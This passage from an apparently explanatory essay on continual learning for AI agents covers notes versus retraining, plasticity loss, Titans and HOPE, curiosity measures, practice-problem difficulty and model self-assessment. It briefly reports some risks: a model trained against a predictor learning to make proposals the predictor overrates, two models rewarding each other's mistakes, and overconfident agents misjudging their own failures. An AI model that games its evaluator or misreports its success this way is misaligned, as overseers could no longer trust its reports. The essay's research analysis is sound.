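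For much useful work, this distinction may not matter. Suppose the invoice agent's developer releases a new model every month, trained partly on customers' corrections. The April model will probably check for swapped labels more often in general, but it is unlikely to identify which supplier swaps them, because one company's corrections would be a tiny part of the training data. A note can supply that fact. Together, the note and the new model do most of what the clerk wants, so the clerk has little reason to care that no single system did all the learning.

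The combination works less well when the knowledge is specific to one workplace and hard to put into words. Patel's editors have that kind of knowledge. If a developer pooled their sessions with those of other podcasts, the next model would learn what podcasters like on average. A critic in the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that a model can pick up the rules of chess from its context, but can't learn to play like the best humans from the number of games they study. The critic thinks a research project with its own new theory would need this kind of fluency. The reply was that Claude can already play an invented game after reading the rules, though with mistakes, and that good notes on those mistakes would make the next copy better. Experiments that compare notes with changes to the weights can test how much such notes help.

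Another commenter proposes training in layers. A legal technology company could fine-tune a general model for law, then for one country's law, and a large firm could fine-tune the result for its own departments. Notes would only have to cover what the training had not. This approach would suit a big law firm much better than a podcast. The commenter thinks it is still rare because general models improve so fast that a specialised one is soon out of date.

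The other way to close the gap is to retrain more often. In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, developers add a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that if the interval shrank to an hour and each new model absorbed the previous hour's lessons, the process would be the same as continual learning. But it also says that a day's or even a month's record of one job is too little data to teach a model new things reliably by fine-tuning. Shorter intervals make that problem worse. Cursor gets enough data by pooling many customers' sessions, so Composer mostly learns what those customers have in common.

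## The view that a different kind of learner is needed

Even with more frequent retraining, a developer still trains a model first and people use it afterward. Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, thinks it was a mistake to separate learning from use. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complains that the field needs the term "continual learning" only because it has come to treat learning as a special phase. "All learning is continual," he says. He estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people.

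### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed's main argument is the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation that it has to keep revising. Bigger computers may not help much. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. An agent that can't hold everything has to decide what to keep and what to forget.

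The hypothesis may explain why Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Synthetic data comes from a model or simulator, which contains only what its makers or its training put into it. Simulated invoices could teach an agent that suppliers sometimes swap two labels, but not which real suppliers do.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, that neural networks trained in different ways converge on the same underlying model of reality. If they do, an agent that had practised on a wide enough range of simulated tasks could work in the real world without further learning.

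The two hypotheses seem to suit different kinds of knowledge. A general objection to artificial practice is hard to defend, because mathematics is the same everywhere and much of the recent progress in AI came from reinforcement learning in environments that developers built. But even a perfect general model of the world wouldn't include one supplier's faulty form. The big world hypothesis also doesn't show that the revisions have to happen in the weights, since an agent can also revise its knowledge by keeping a note about the supplier.

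### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network may gradually become unable to learn even if its developer keeps training it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this effect, which differs from catastrophic forgetting. An invoice agent that had lost plasticity might still read its old suppliers' forms but would struggle to learn a new supplier's form.

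The team, which includes Sutton, took 1,000 classes of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and paired them to make tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 600 small pictures from each class, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 100 others from each. It kept its weights for the next task, except those in the final layer, which were reset. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

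The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which is too simple to build up features in stages, and with some settings it did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

A network is made of units that each combine the signals they receive and pass on a result. Before training, random weights make the units differ. Dohare and colleagues found that after long training, many units were almost always inactive and others had become alike, which left little variety for new learning to build on.

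Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units. (Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change.) After each ordinary training step, the algorithm does the following in every layer except the last:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates the unit's utility, a running score of how much the unit contributes to the next layer. For unit $i$ the update is

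$$u_i \leftarrow \beta u_i + (1-\beta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\beta$ is 0.99, which makes the score change slowly.

2. It finds the units above a minimum age, which was 100 steps in the ImageNet experiment. Without this protection it would delete new units before they could become useful.
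3. It multiplies the number of these units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, it resets the eligible unit with the lowest utility and takes 1 off the counter. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights, age and utility all go to zero.

Because the outgoing weights start at zero, a new unit has no effect until training changes them. Resets are rare. In one experiment, a replacement rate of 0.00001 in a layer of 512 units meant about one reset every 200 steps.

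With this change, the ImageNet network kept its ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. In another experiment, a larger network learned to recognize 100 classes of pictures, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Continual backpropagation removed the gap. The worst failure was in a simulated ant learning to walk. Under a standard reinforcement learning method, which developers also use on language models, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings hadn't changed. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it was still improving at 50 million steps.

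These results are good evidence that plasticity loss is real, but weaker evidence that AI needs a new kind of learner. On ImageNet, penalising large weights, an ordinary technique, also kept the network able to learn, though continual backpropagation did better. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is not inherent in deep learning. They used small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. In a test on handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity, though even the biggest lost some. The loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a model that its developer updates only a few times may never lose plasticity. A system that learned every day for years would be at greater risk.

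Sutton goes further in the Sequoia Capital interview, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments don't establish that. In the test with 100 classes, the team kept training on the old classes to study plasticity separately from forgetting. Resetting only little-used units avoids some damage, but ordinary training steps still change all the others. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) continues work on the method, testing it on robotics with a utility score that favours units with more room to change.

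### Learning linear algebra from the context window

Plasticity matters only if a system's weights have to change. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended discovery requires such changes. He imagines training a model to imitate a program as it learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds, from random play to skilled play. The program improves by changing its weights, but the imitator's weights stay frozen after training. To improve in the same way, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes while calculating its next move, which Byrnes considers impossible. By the same reasoning, a model that imitates text written by people doesn't acquire their way of learning.

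In the discussion below the post, Byrnes gives an example closer to research. Suppose a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data and puts several textbooks on the subject in the model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further.

Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. The number of layers limits how many unfamiliar ideas the model can build on one another in one pass. The model can write down its reasoning, but it interprets those notes with the same weights on the next pass, so he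 regards them as no different from additional textbook text. Weeks of study, by contrast, change a student's brain, and sentences that once meant nothing to her become easy to read.

Byrnes doubts that frozen models with long contexts, sealed off for the equivalent of a century, would invent whole new fields of science. If he is right, Amodei's "country of geniuses" could not consist of such models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the similar but more cautious claim that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changes to the weights could form new ones.

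One commenter replies that written reasoning gets around the limit on layers because it feeds the last layer's output back into the first. A model might describe a matrix in terms it already understands, and later passes could read that description quickly. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own network. The commenter concedes that current models would fail the linear algebra test and that this training would be inefficient. Byrnes answers that good textbooks already contain such explanations. They therefore disagree about whether any text could make eigenvectors clear to a frozen network in one pass. The commenter adds that AI research may not require anything so deep, since its basic concepts are already in the training data.

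Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. Another commenter offered a published counterexample, a frozen model that had been trained on records of another agent's learning and then seemed to learn by itself. Byrnes objected that the model might have just copied good strategies from later in the records, and the commenter admitted misreading the main graph. As a better test, Byrnes suggested ending the records while the agent is still improving and checking whether the model then beats every score it has seen.

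Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That impression is weaker evidence for his case now that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported in November 2026. The proof doesn't refute his main argument, because the model had studied number theory in training and a computer could check its work. Byrnes had already noted that people made progress in mathematics without a computer to check theirs. He also doesn't claim that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

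### A memory that changes as the model reads

Byrnes's objection might not apply to a network that changes some of its weights as it reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a family of such networks from Google Research. A Titans model uses ordinary attention, which relates each token to others in the context, only over a limited stretch of text. For older material, it relies on a small extra network, the memory module, whose weights change most when the input is surprising.

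For each token $x_t$, the model calculates a key $k_t$, which works like an index entry, and a value $v_t$, which is the content to store under it. The module $M$ should return the value when it receives the key, so its error is

$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient of this error serves as the measure of surprise. The module's weights then change in two steps:

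$$S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ sets how much the new surprise counts, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory fades. $S_t$ also carries over a share $\beta_t$ of earlier surprise, because the text after a surprising event is often worth storing even if it is predictable. The model calculates all three numbers from the input, using rules it learned in training, so in a narrow sense it selects what to memorise. To recall something, it sends a query through the module without changing the module.

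The models had between 170 million and 760 million weights and trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, two versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary transformer, the design behind current language models. In one test of finding a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the best version scored 95.2%, and three rival designs that also compress their context scored zero. After fine-tuning, a small Titans model beat GPT-4 at combining facts scattered through very long documents. Forgetting helped the memory module, whose accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6% without the fading term.

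*Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilds the design, reports that the original paper's results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. A bigger limitation is that the memory doesn't last. According to *ATLAS* (2025), which develops Titans further, typically no learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Titans is therefore closer to a very efficient context window than to continual learning. An invoice agent built this way could remember Monday's correction through a long session, then repeat the mistake on Tuesday if its memory was cleared overnight.

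### Parts that learn at different speeds

An ordinary transformer has two extremes of speed. Attention responds to every new token, and the weights that hold general knowledge never change after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose a range of speeds between them, partly inspired by the brain's fast and slow rhythms. They divide the knowledge-holding part of the network into a chain of blocks. If block $j$ has weights $\theta_j$ and updates every $C_j$ tokens, then at each update it changes by

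$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta_j \sum_{\text{last } C_j \text{ tokens}} \nabla L(\theta_j; x_i)$$

and it stays the same in between. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it, and the design gives the fast block a way to recover it.

HOPE, the model that Behrouz and colleagues built on this idea, joins the chain of blocks to a version of Titans that also adjusts how it learns. They trained versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights from scratch. The larger one averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for an ordinary transformer. Removing the chain of blocks lowered reasoning accuracy slightly, from 58.1% to 57.3%. Transformers remained better at recalling exact details. On one test of extracting information from documents, the transformer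 scored 67.3% and HOPE 41.9%.

The experiments on learning in sequence are more relevant. Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights, by making their blocks update at different speeds and training them on another 15 billion tokens. These models did better than several established methods at learning to sort text into a growing number of categories. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in the context. With ordinary in-context learning, performance fell almost to its level before the model saw the material. HOPE with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the results of in-context learning when each language is learned separately.

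Transformer reports that the roboticist Chris Paxton compared HOPE's 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and thought HOPE was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The converted Llama models are larger than the HOPE model in Paxton's comparison, but still small. Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and that such designs were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Behrouz also doubted that the work was enough for continual learning.

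Behrouz and colleagues agree that they haven't solved catastrophic forgetting, and they argue that a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information, which fits the big world hypothesis. The amount of forgetting is also a poor measure of success by itself, since some lessons, such as the rule about swapped labels, go out of date. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* argues that existing tests don't show whether a system has really absorbed new information. Its benchmark checks, among other things, whether a system updates outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old knowledge, and uses a fact when the question only hints at it.

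Liu sets an even higher standard for human-level learning. A system would have to find its own training data and work out what problem it faces. It would also have to take in new information without overwriting old memories, and select which of its parts to update and when. Liu warns that several learning systems running side by side can be very hard to control, because nobody can tell which one caused a mistake.

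Titans and HOPE mainly address how to keep old memories. The simulated ant produces its own data by moving around, but the researchers decided that it should walk and how to reward it. People also chose the texts and defined the tasks in the tests of HOPE. A faster or more durable way of changing the weights wouldn't remove the need for those decisions. An ordinary language model can already read a clerk's correction and suggest what went wrong, so it may be better at deciding what to learn than designs that are better at storing what they learn.

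## Can a system tell what is worth learning?

To learn on the job without supervision, the invoice agent has to pick out the few invoices it can learn from, preferably before doing much work on them. Since 1990, researchers have proposed several measures of what is worth learning, at first for robots and simple simulated agents. More recent studies test whether language models can choose for themselves what to learn.

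### Surprise and the noise trap

The simplest measure is prediction error. The learner predicts what will happen next and then studies whatever it predicted worst. If it takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and the next situation is $s_{t+1}$, the error is

$$e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) = \lVert f_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

where $f_{\theta_t}$ is the prediction the learner makes with its present weights $\theta_t$. A curious agent receives this error as a reward, so reinforcement learning steers it towards things it can't yet predict. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems of this kind in 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, admits that they relied on an optimistic assumption, that a learner will improve wherever its error is high.

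That assumption fails for random events. Nobody can predict the next picture on a television showing static, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although in very long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal.

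A system that seeks out prediction errors can get stuck even on something that isn't truly random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. An invoice agent that followed its prediction errors would have a similar problem with bank reference numbers, which look different every time and contain nothing it could use.

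### Rewarding progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. The simplest version compares the error on one event before and after the learner trains on it:

$$\text{progress} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

Training on static doesn't help a learner predict the next burst of static, so its progress is zero on average. Progress is also zero on anything the learner has already mastered. An agent that seeks progress therefore moves on from both a dark room, where nothing changes, and a screen full of noise.

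One comparison is a shaky measurement, since the error can fall by luck. Oudeyer and colleagues take the average error $\bar{e}$ over about 25 predictions and compare it with the same average about 15 predictions earlier:

$$\text{progress}_t = \bar{e}_{t-15} - \bar{e}_t$$

They also found that the comparison has to stay within one kind of activity. If a robot stops practising a difficult grip and starts following a moving light, its error may drop simply because the light is easier to predict. A robot rewarded for that drop would learn to keep switching tasks. Their system divides the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and tracks the error in each one. In a test on a baby's play mat, a real robot began with things that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those it couldn't learn.

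A related measure, information gain, is the amount by which an observation changes the learner's beliefs. If $P(h)$ is the probability of explanation $h$ before observation $x$, and $P(h \mid x)$ is its probability afterwards, the gain in bits is

$$\text{gain}(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x) \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(h)}$$

The expected gain is the average gain over the observations that might occur, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the invoice agent thinks it equally likely that the supplier swaps two labels and that the clerk made a slip. Checking an old invoice that would show which explanation is right has an expected gain of 1 bit. If the agent were already 95% sure, the same check would have an expected gain of only about 0.29 bits. Static has no expected gain, because any given random picture is equally likely under every explanation.

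*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several of these rewards in a simulated grid of 900 squares. Each square showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid the patterns were fixed, so the agent could learn them, and in the other half they were random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the errors on the learnable half were as follows:

| What the agent sought | Remaining error |
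|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Squares it had visited least | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above the estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise | 1.74 |

A learner that guessed grey for every pixel would score about 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction error had learned essentially nothing. The agent that sought progress escaped the trap but still did worse than one that moved at random, partly because the grid has no obstacles, so a wandering agent often reaches the learnable half, and partly because progress on one event is a noisy signal.

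Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain on each square after learning, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. The second network quickly learned which squares were unlearnable, because it is easier to learn how predictable something is than to predict it. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The method hasn't been tried outside this small world.

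### Judging before the effort

A learner can measure learning progress only after studying something, which is too late to save the effort of studying it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a self-improving system needs a forecast instead. Expected information gain is a forecast of a kind, but the computation needed to find the best plan grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

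A system could try to learn such forecasts from experience. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is hard. As the learner improves, what counts as interesting changes. Each measurement of real progress may require a full training run. When a large batch of examples improves a model, it is very difficult to tell which examples caused the improvement.

Their mathematical result is more encouraging. They treat learning as a search for ever shorter programs that reproduce the data, and show that past progress is evidence of future progress. The chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer program matched this result. It supports the common-sense rule of giving up on a subject after a long period without improvement, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two subjects the learner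 has never tried.

### Practice problems of middling difficulty

For practice problems, a learner can make a cheap estimate from a few attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of the reward, which measures how mixed the results are, is

$$E[r^2] - E[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) defines a problem's learnability as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving it, and estimates this from repeated attempts. Learnability is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.02 or 0.98. A problem that the model solves on three tries out of eight has an estimated learnability of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.23.

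Mixed results matter because of how a common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, works. The model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens the rest. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. With $G$ attempts, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

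With eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is below 1% when the success rate $p$ is 0.5 and about 85% when $p$ is 0.02 or 0.98. Problems with such extreme success rates are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how many of more than 215,000 mathematics problems would teach a model nothing, using the success rates of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The share is 44% with eight attempts per problem and 17% with 64.

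Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that the size of the training update is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times D$$

where $D$ measures how differently the correct and incorrect attempts would change the weights. The first factor is 0.5 for a problem of middling difficulty and 0.14 at either extreme, so the penalty for choosing badly is milder than the variance suggests. The second factor guards against another version of the noise trap. If a problem asks the model to guess a coin toss, $p$ is 0.5 and the variance is as high as it can be, but right and wrong guesses look alike, so $D$ is zero on average. A system that picked problems by variance alone would still waste time on coin tosses, and on problems with unreliable marking.

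Experiments mostly support middling difficulty as a starting rule. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that aiming for a success rate of 0.5 worked better than 0.3 or 0.7. However, *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that models did better if they moved on to moderately harder problems later in training, and worse if the problems then got harder still. According to *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), hard problems are the most valuable when a developer can afford to label only a limited number.

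### What a note is worth

An agent can learn something useless from a problem of the right difficulty. The invoice agent, for example, might steadily improve at recognising suppliers' logos, which never affect a payment. Schmidhuber's theory assumes that a better understanding of the past can only help with future tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. For an agent with a job, a better measure is expected usefulness, which is how much a lesson is likely to improve later work, minus the resources it takes and any harm it does. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) analyses curiosity in similar terms, as the value of the information an agent gains. Watching static has no such value, even when the agent's prediction error is large.

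As an illustration with invented prices, suppose that working out the supplier's swapped labels afresh costs $2 each time. A stored note costs $3 to write and check and $0.10 to look up. It is right 90% of the time, which saves the $2. When it is wrong, the mistake costs $4 and the agent still has to work out the answer. If the quirk comes up $n$ more times, the note's net value in dollars is

$$V(n) = n\,(0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 4 - 0.10) - 3 = 1.30\,n - 3$$

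The note loses $0.40 over two recurrences, becomes profitable at the third, and gains $62 over 50. A note that was right less than about 68% of the time would lose money however often the agent used it.

The hard part is forecasting $n$. One correction gives the agent almost no information about how many invoices the supplier will send, whether the company will keep the supplier, or when somebody will repair the form. The agent can look up last year's invoice count, but the clerk may know that the supplier is about to close. After a repair, each wrong correction would cost $4.10, so reading 16 invoices with the outdated note would offset the $62.

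A cheap note can be worth writing even when the forecast is not very good. With a one-in-ten chance of 50 recurrences and otherwise none, the note would still be worth $3.50 on average. A lesson that cost $50 to store, perhaps because it required retraining and new safety tests, would need 39 recurrences to pay for itself. So an agent that forecasts poorly can still write many notes, provided that it checks them and deletes the bad ones, but it should be much more selective about expensive lessons.

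### Do models know what they can't do?

To choose its own practice, a model needs some idea of which tasks it would fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer Claude models did this better than older ones, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

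The second experiment offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model earned $1 if it accepted a programming task and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and could also decline. The tasks were chosen so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its average profit stayed near zero. The models' decisions were reasonable given how likely they thought they were to succeed, so the problem was that their estimates were inaccurate. Even the models that improved did so mostly by becoming more cautious in general, and they became only slightly better at telling which contracts to decline.

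Barkan and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectation, most models didn't judge themselves better once they had started a task, in a test on 500 longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason step by step were no better at judging themselves than the others. Agents may still be overconfident after they finish. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one Gemini agent put its chance of success at 77% after finishing its work, when the true rate was 22%. Prompting agents to look for faults in the work reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

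The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and the problem has persisted since. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them overestimated it. On the easier of two benchmarks, the overestimate was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller one. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their performance fell.

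Errors of this size would affect a model's choice of practice. A model that overrated itself by 40 percentage points on every problem and picked those it expected to solve half the time would solve only one in ten. The variance of its reward would be 0.09 instead of 0.25. A constant error like this is easy to correct from a record of past results, and a model with a grader can attempt each problem several times and count its successes. To choose practice, a model needs a good ranking of problems more than accurate percentages.

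Overconfidence does more damage on workplace tasks, which often have no grader. An agent that judges that it entered an invoice correctly has no reason to look for a lesson. In the running example, the clerk's correction shows the agent its mistake. Without the clerk, an agent as overconfident as the one in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* would overlook many of its failures, and its notes might record bad methods as good ones.

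### Choosing data and goals

Predicting which data will help is more promising, at least when the prediction is based on measured results. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a separate small model to read a problem and predict how mixed the main model's successes and failures on it would be. It could do this even for problems the main model had never attempted. Five models trained on the problems it chose matched the final accuracy of ordinary training in 28% to 64% fewer steps. However, the small model learned from the main model's recent successes and failures, so the main model never had to assess itself.

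Other recent systems let a language model propose what to learn and then test the proposal. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent writes a program that selects documents for pretraining. The system trains a small model on the selection, tests it, and returns the score to the agent, which uses it to write a better program. *AutoTrainess* (2026) relies more on human guidance. Its agents train other models, but they choose data by following written instructions to start from observed failures and avoid material that would leak the test answers.

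Testing every proposal takes a lot of compute, so *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tries to train better judgement directly. A language model proposes changes to another model's training, and a predictor built from the records of past experiments scores most of the proposals, using less compute than real tests would. The predictor can be wrong about unfamiliar proposals, and reinforcement learning would then teach the language model to make proposals that the predictor overrates. The method therefore runs real experiments on the proposals that the training has come to favour. The language model can't rely on memorising a fixed list of good changes, because a change that helps one model may not help another.

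That also counts against asking a language model what looks interesting. The model predicts what a person would want to learn next, and it has no special access to the gaps in its own knowledge, which may be very different from a person's. Some systems use this method anyway, on the theory that models have absorbed human ideas of what is worth exploring, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that it has worked in practice. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) goes further, arguing that a system that generates its own training data has no internal way to tell good data from bad and needs an external test. Adding a second model as a checker wouldn't be enough, because the two could come to reward each other's mistakes.

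Language models also don't choose goals as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained hidden clues to others. A surprise test followed, covering all six potions and two new ones whose recipes a player could work out from the rest.

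People gradually explored, and different people chose different potions. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly badly. Asking the models to reason first, or to act as a university student, made little difference. The players didn't know about the test, so a model that repeated a successful recipe hadn't disobeyed any instruction. The experiment is evidence about what models tend to do when left alone. Clear instructions to prepare for a test might produce better choices, but a self-directed learner is supposed to prepare for tasks that nobody has announced.

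The 50 runs of each model also varied little. This matters for Patel's idea of pooling what many copies learn, because a thousand copies of one model might all practise the same potion, whereas a thousand people would probably cover them all.

### Choosing what to keep

An agent has to decide which part of its experience to save. *S3Gym* (2026), from a team including ByteDance researchers, tests this in seven text-based games, including chess, Tetris and Minesweeper. A model plays freely and scores each of its own moves without ever seeing the true scores. It then plays a stricter version of the game with the full history of its earlier play, with a summary it wrote, or after training on its own games.

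The results varied a lot between models and games. Summaries helped when a game could be reduced to a few strategic rules, but were often worse than the full history when success depended on exact details of the position. Training made performance much better in some games and much worse in others. The model had to recognise a good move and then turn that judgement into advice it could use later. The invoice agent could fail at the second step if it correctly noticed that Monday's entry was wrong but wrote a note that said only "check invoices carefully".

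A good note also has to identify what caused the result. *S3Gym* cites an audit of agents doing simulated household tasks, in which researchers replayed the tasks to find which steps had made a difference. Neither scores from a language model judge nor the agent's own confidence identified those steps better than chance. An agent that can't tell which steps mattered would often save the wrong part of a successful attempt.

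Training may improve these choices. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) tries something close to the proposal in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, fine-tuning one model to write reflections on past attempts that help the agent with tasks it hasn't seen. It concludes that models can be taught the skill of learning from experience, which fits the suspicion that this skill doesn't come automatically with general competence.

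None of these tests measures how well a system predicts whether a situation will recur, the forecast that decided the value of the invoice note. In the games, the same kind of situation is certain to return, whereas at work the agent has to guess. A company could test this by showing a model last year's corrections from its own records and asking which problems came up again.

### Who should direct the learning

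In the systems that work best so far, people design the process by which the model learns. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this can't continue if agents are to keep improving across many kinds of work. They say that such agents need their own metacognition, which means knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They divide it into three parts:

- Knowledge of what the agent can do, what a task requires and which ways of learning suit it.
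- Planning what to learn and how to learn it.
- Evaluation of whether the learning worked, so that the next plan is better.

People mostly supply all three. Liu and van der Schaar expect this to fail in two situations. A fixed procedure may stop working when the agent moves to a new kind of task, such as one without the checkable answers the procedure relies on. It may also stop working as the agent improves, for example if the agent becomes better at producing solutions than at checking them.

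Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills, proposes its next task and saves each new skill as a short program. It did better than versions that followed a fixed plan, including one designed by experts. But Voyager never changed how it learned, and Liu and van der Schaar found few if any agents that did. They acknowledge that their claim about sustained improvement still needs systematic tests.

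Experiments since then have had mixed results. Overconfident agents that can't tell which steps mattered are poorly suited to directing their own learning. But Mahrooghi and colleagues' small model shows that a system can acquire part of the first ability, knowing what it can do, by learning from a record of its results, without introspection. The record has to be trustworthy, and in mathematics a computer can easily supply one.

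Liu and van der Schaar suggest that people share the work with the agent and hand over more of it as the agent earns trust, because an agent left entirely to itself might get stuck in unproductive study or drift away from what people want. An accounts department, for example, could let its invoice agent write whatever notes it liked, compare how often payments failed to match with and without each note, and delete the notes that didn't help.

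## Does practice that a model sets itself make it more capable?

The accounts department can delete bad notes because it sees which payments failed to match. A model that sets its own exercises needs a similar check, or it may reinforce its mistakes. The argument for learning on the job depends on such practice making a system more capable. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether it does in small language models, mostly in mathematics and programming.

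Most of these systems run the same loop. One copy of a model writes a problem, and the same model or a second copy attempts it several times. A checker scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates the solver and usually the writer too. The solver gets a reward for correct answers, and the writer gets one for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, since the solver learns most from those. As the solver improves, the writer stops getting rewards for the old problems and has to write harder ones.

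Game-playing programs used a similar idea years earlier. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. But a model that invents a mathematics problem doesn't automatically know the answer, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won.

### Absolute Zero

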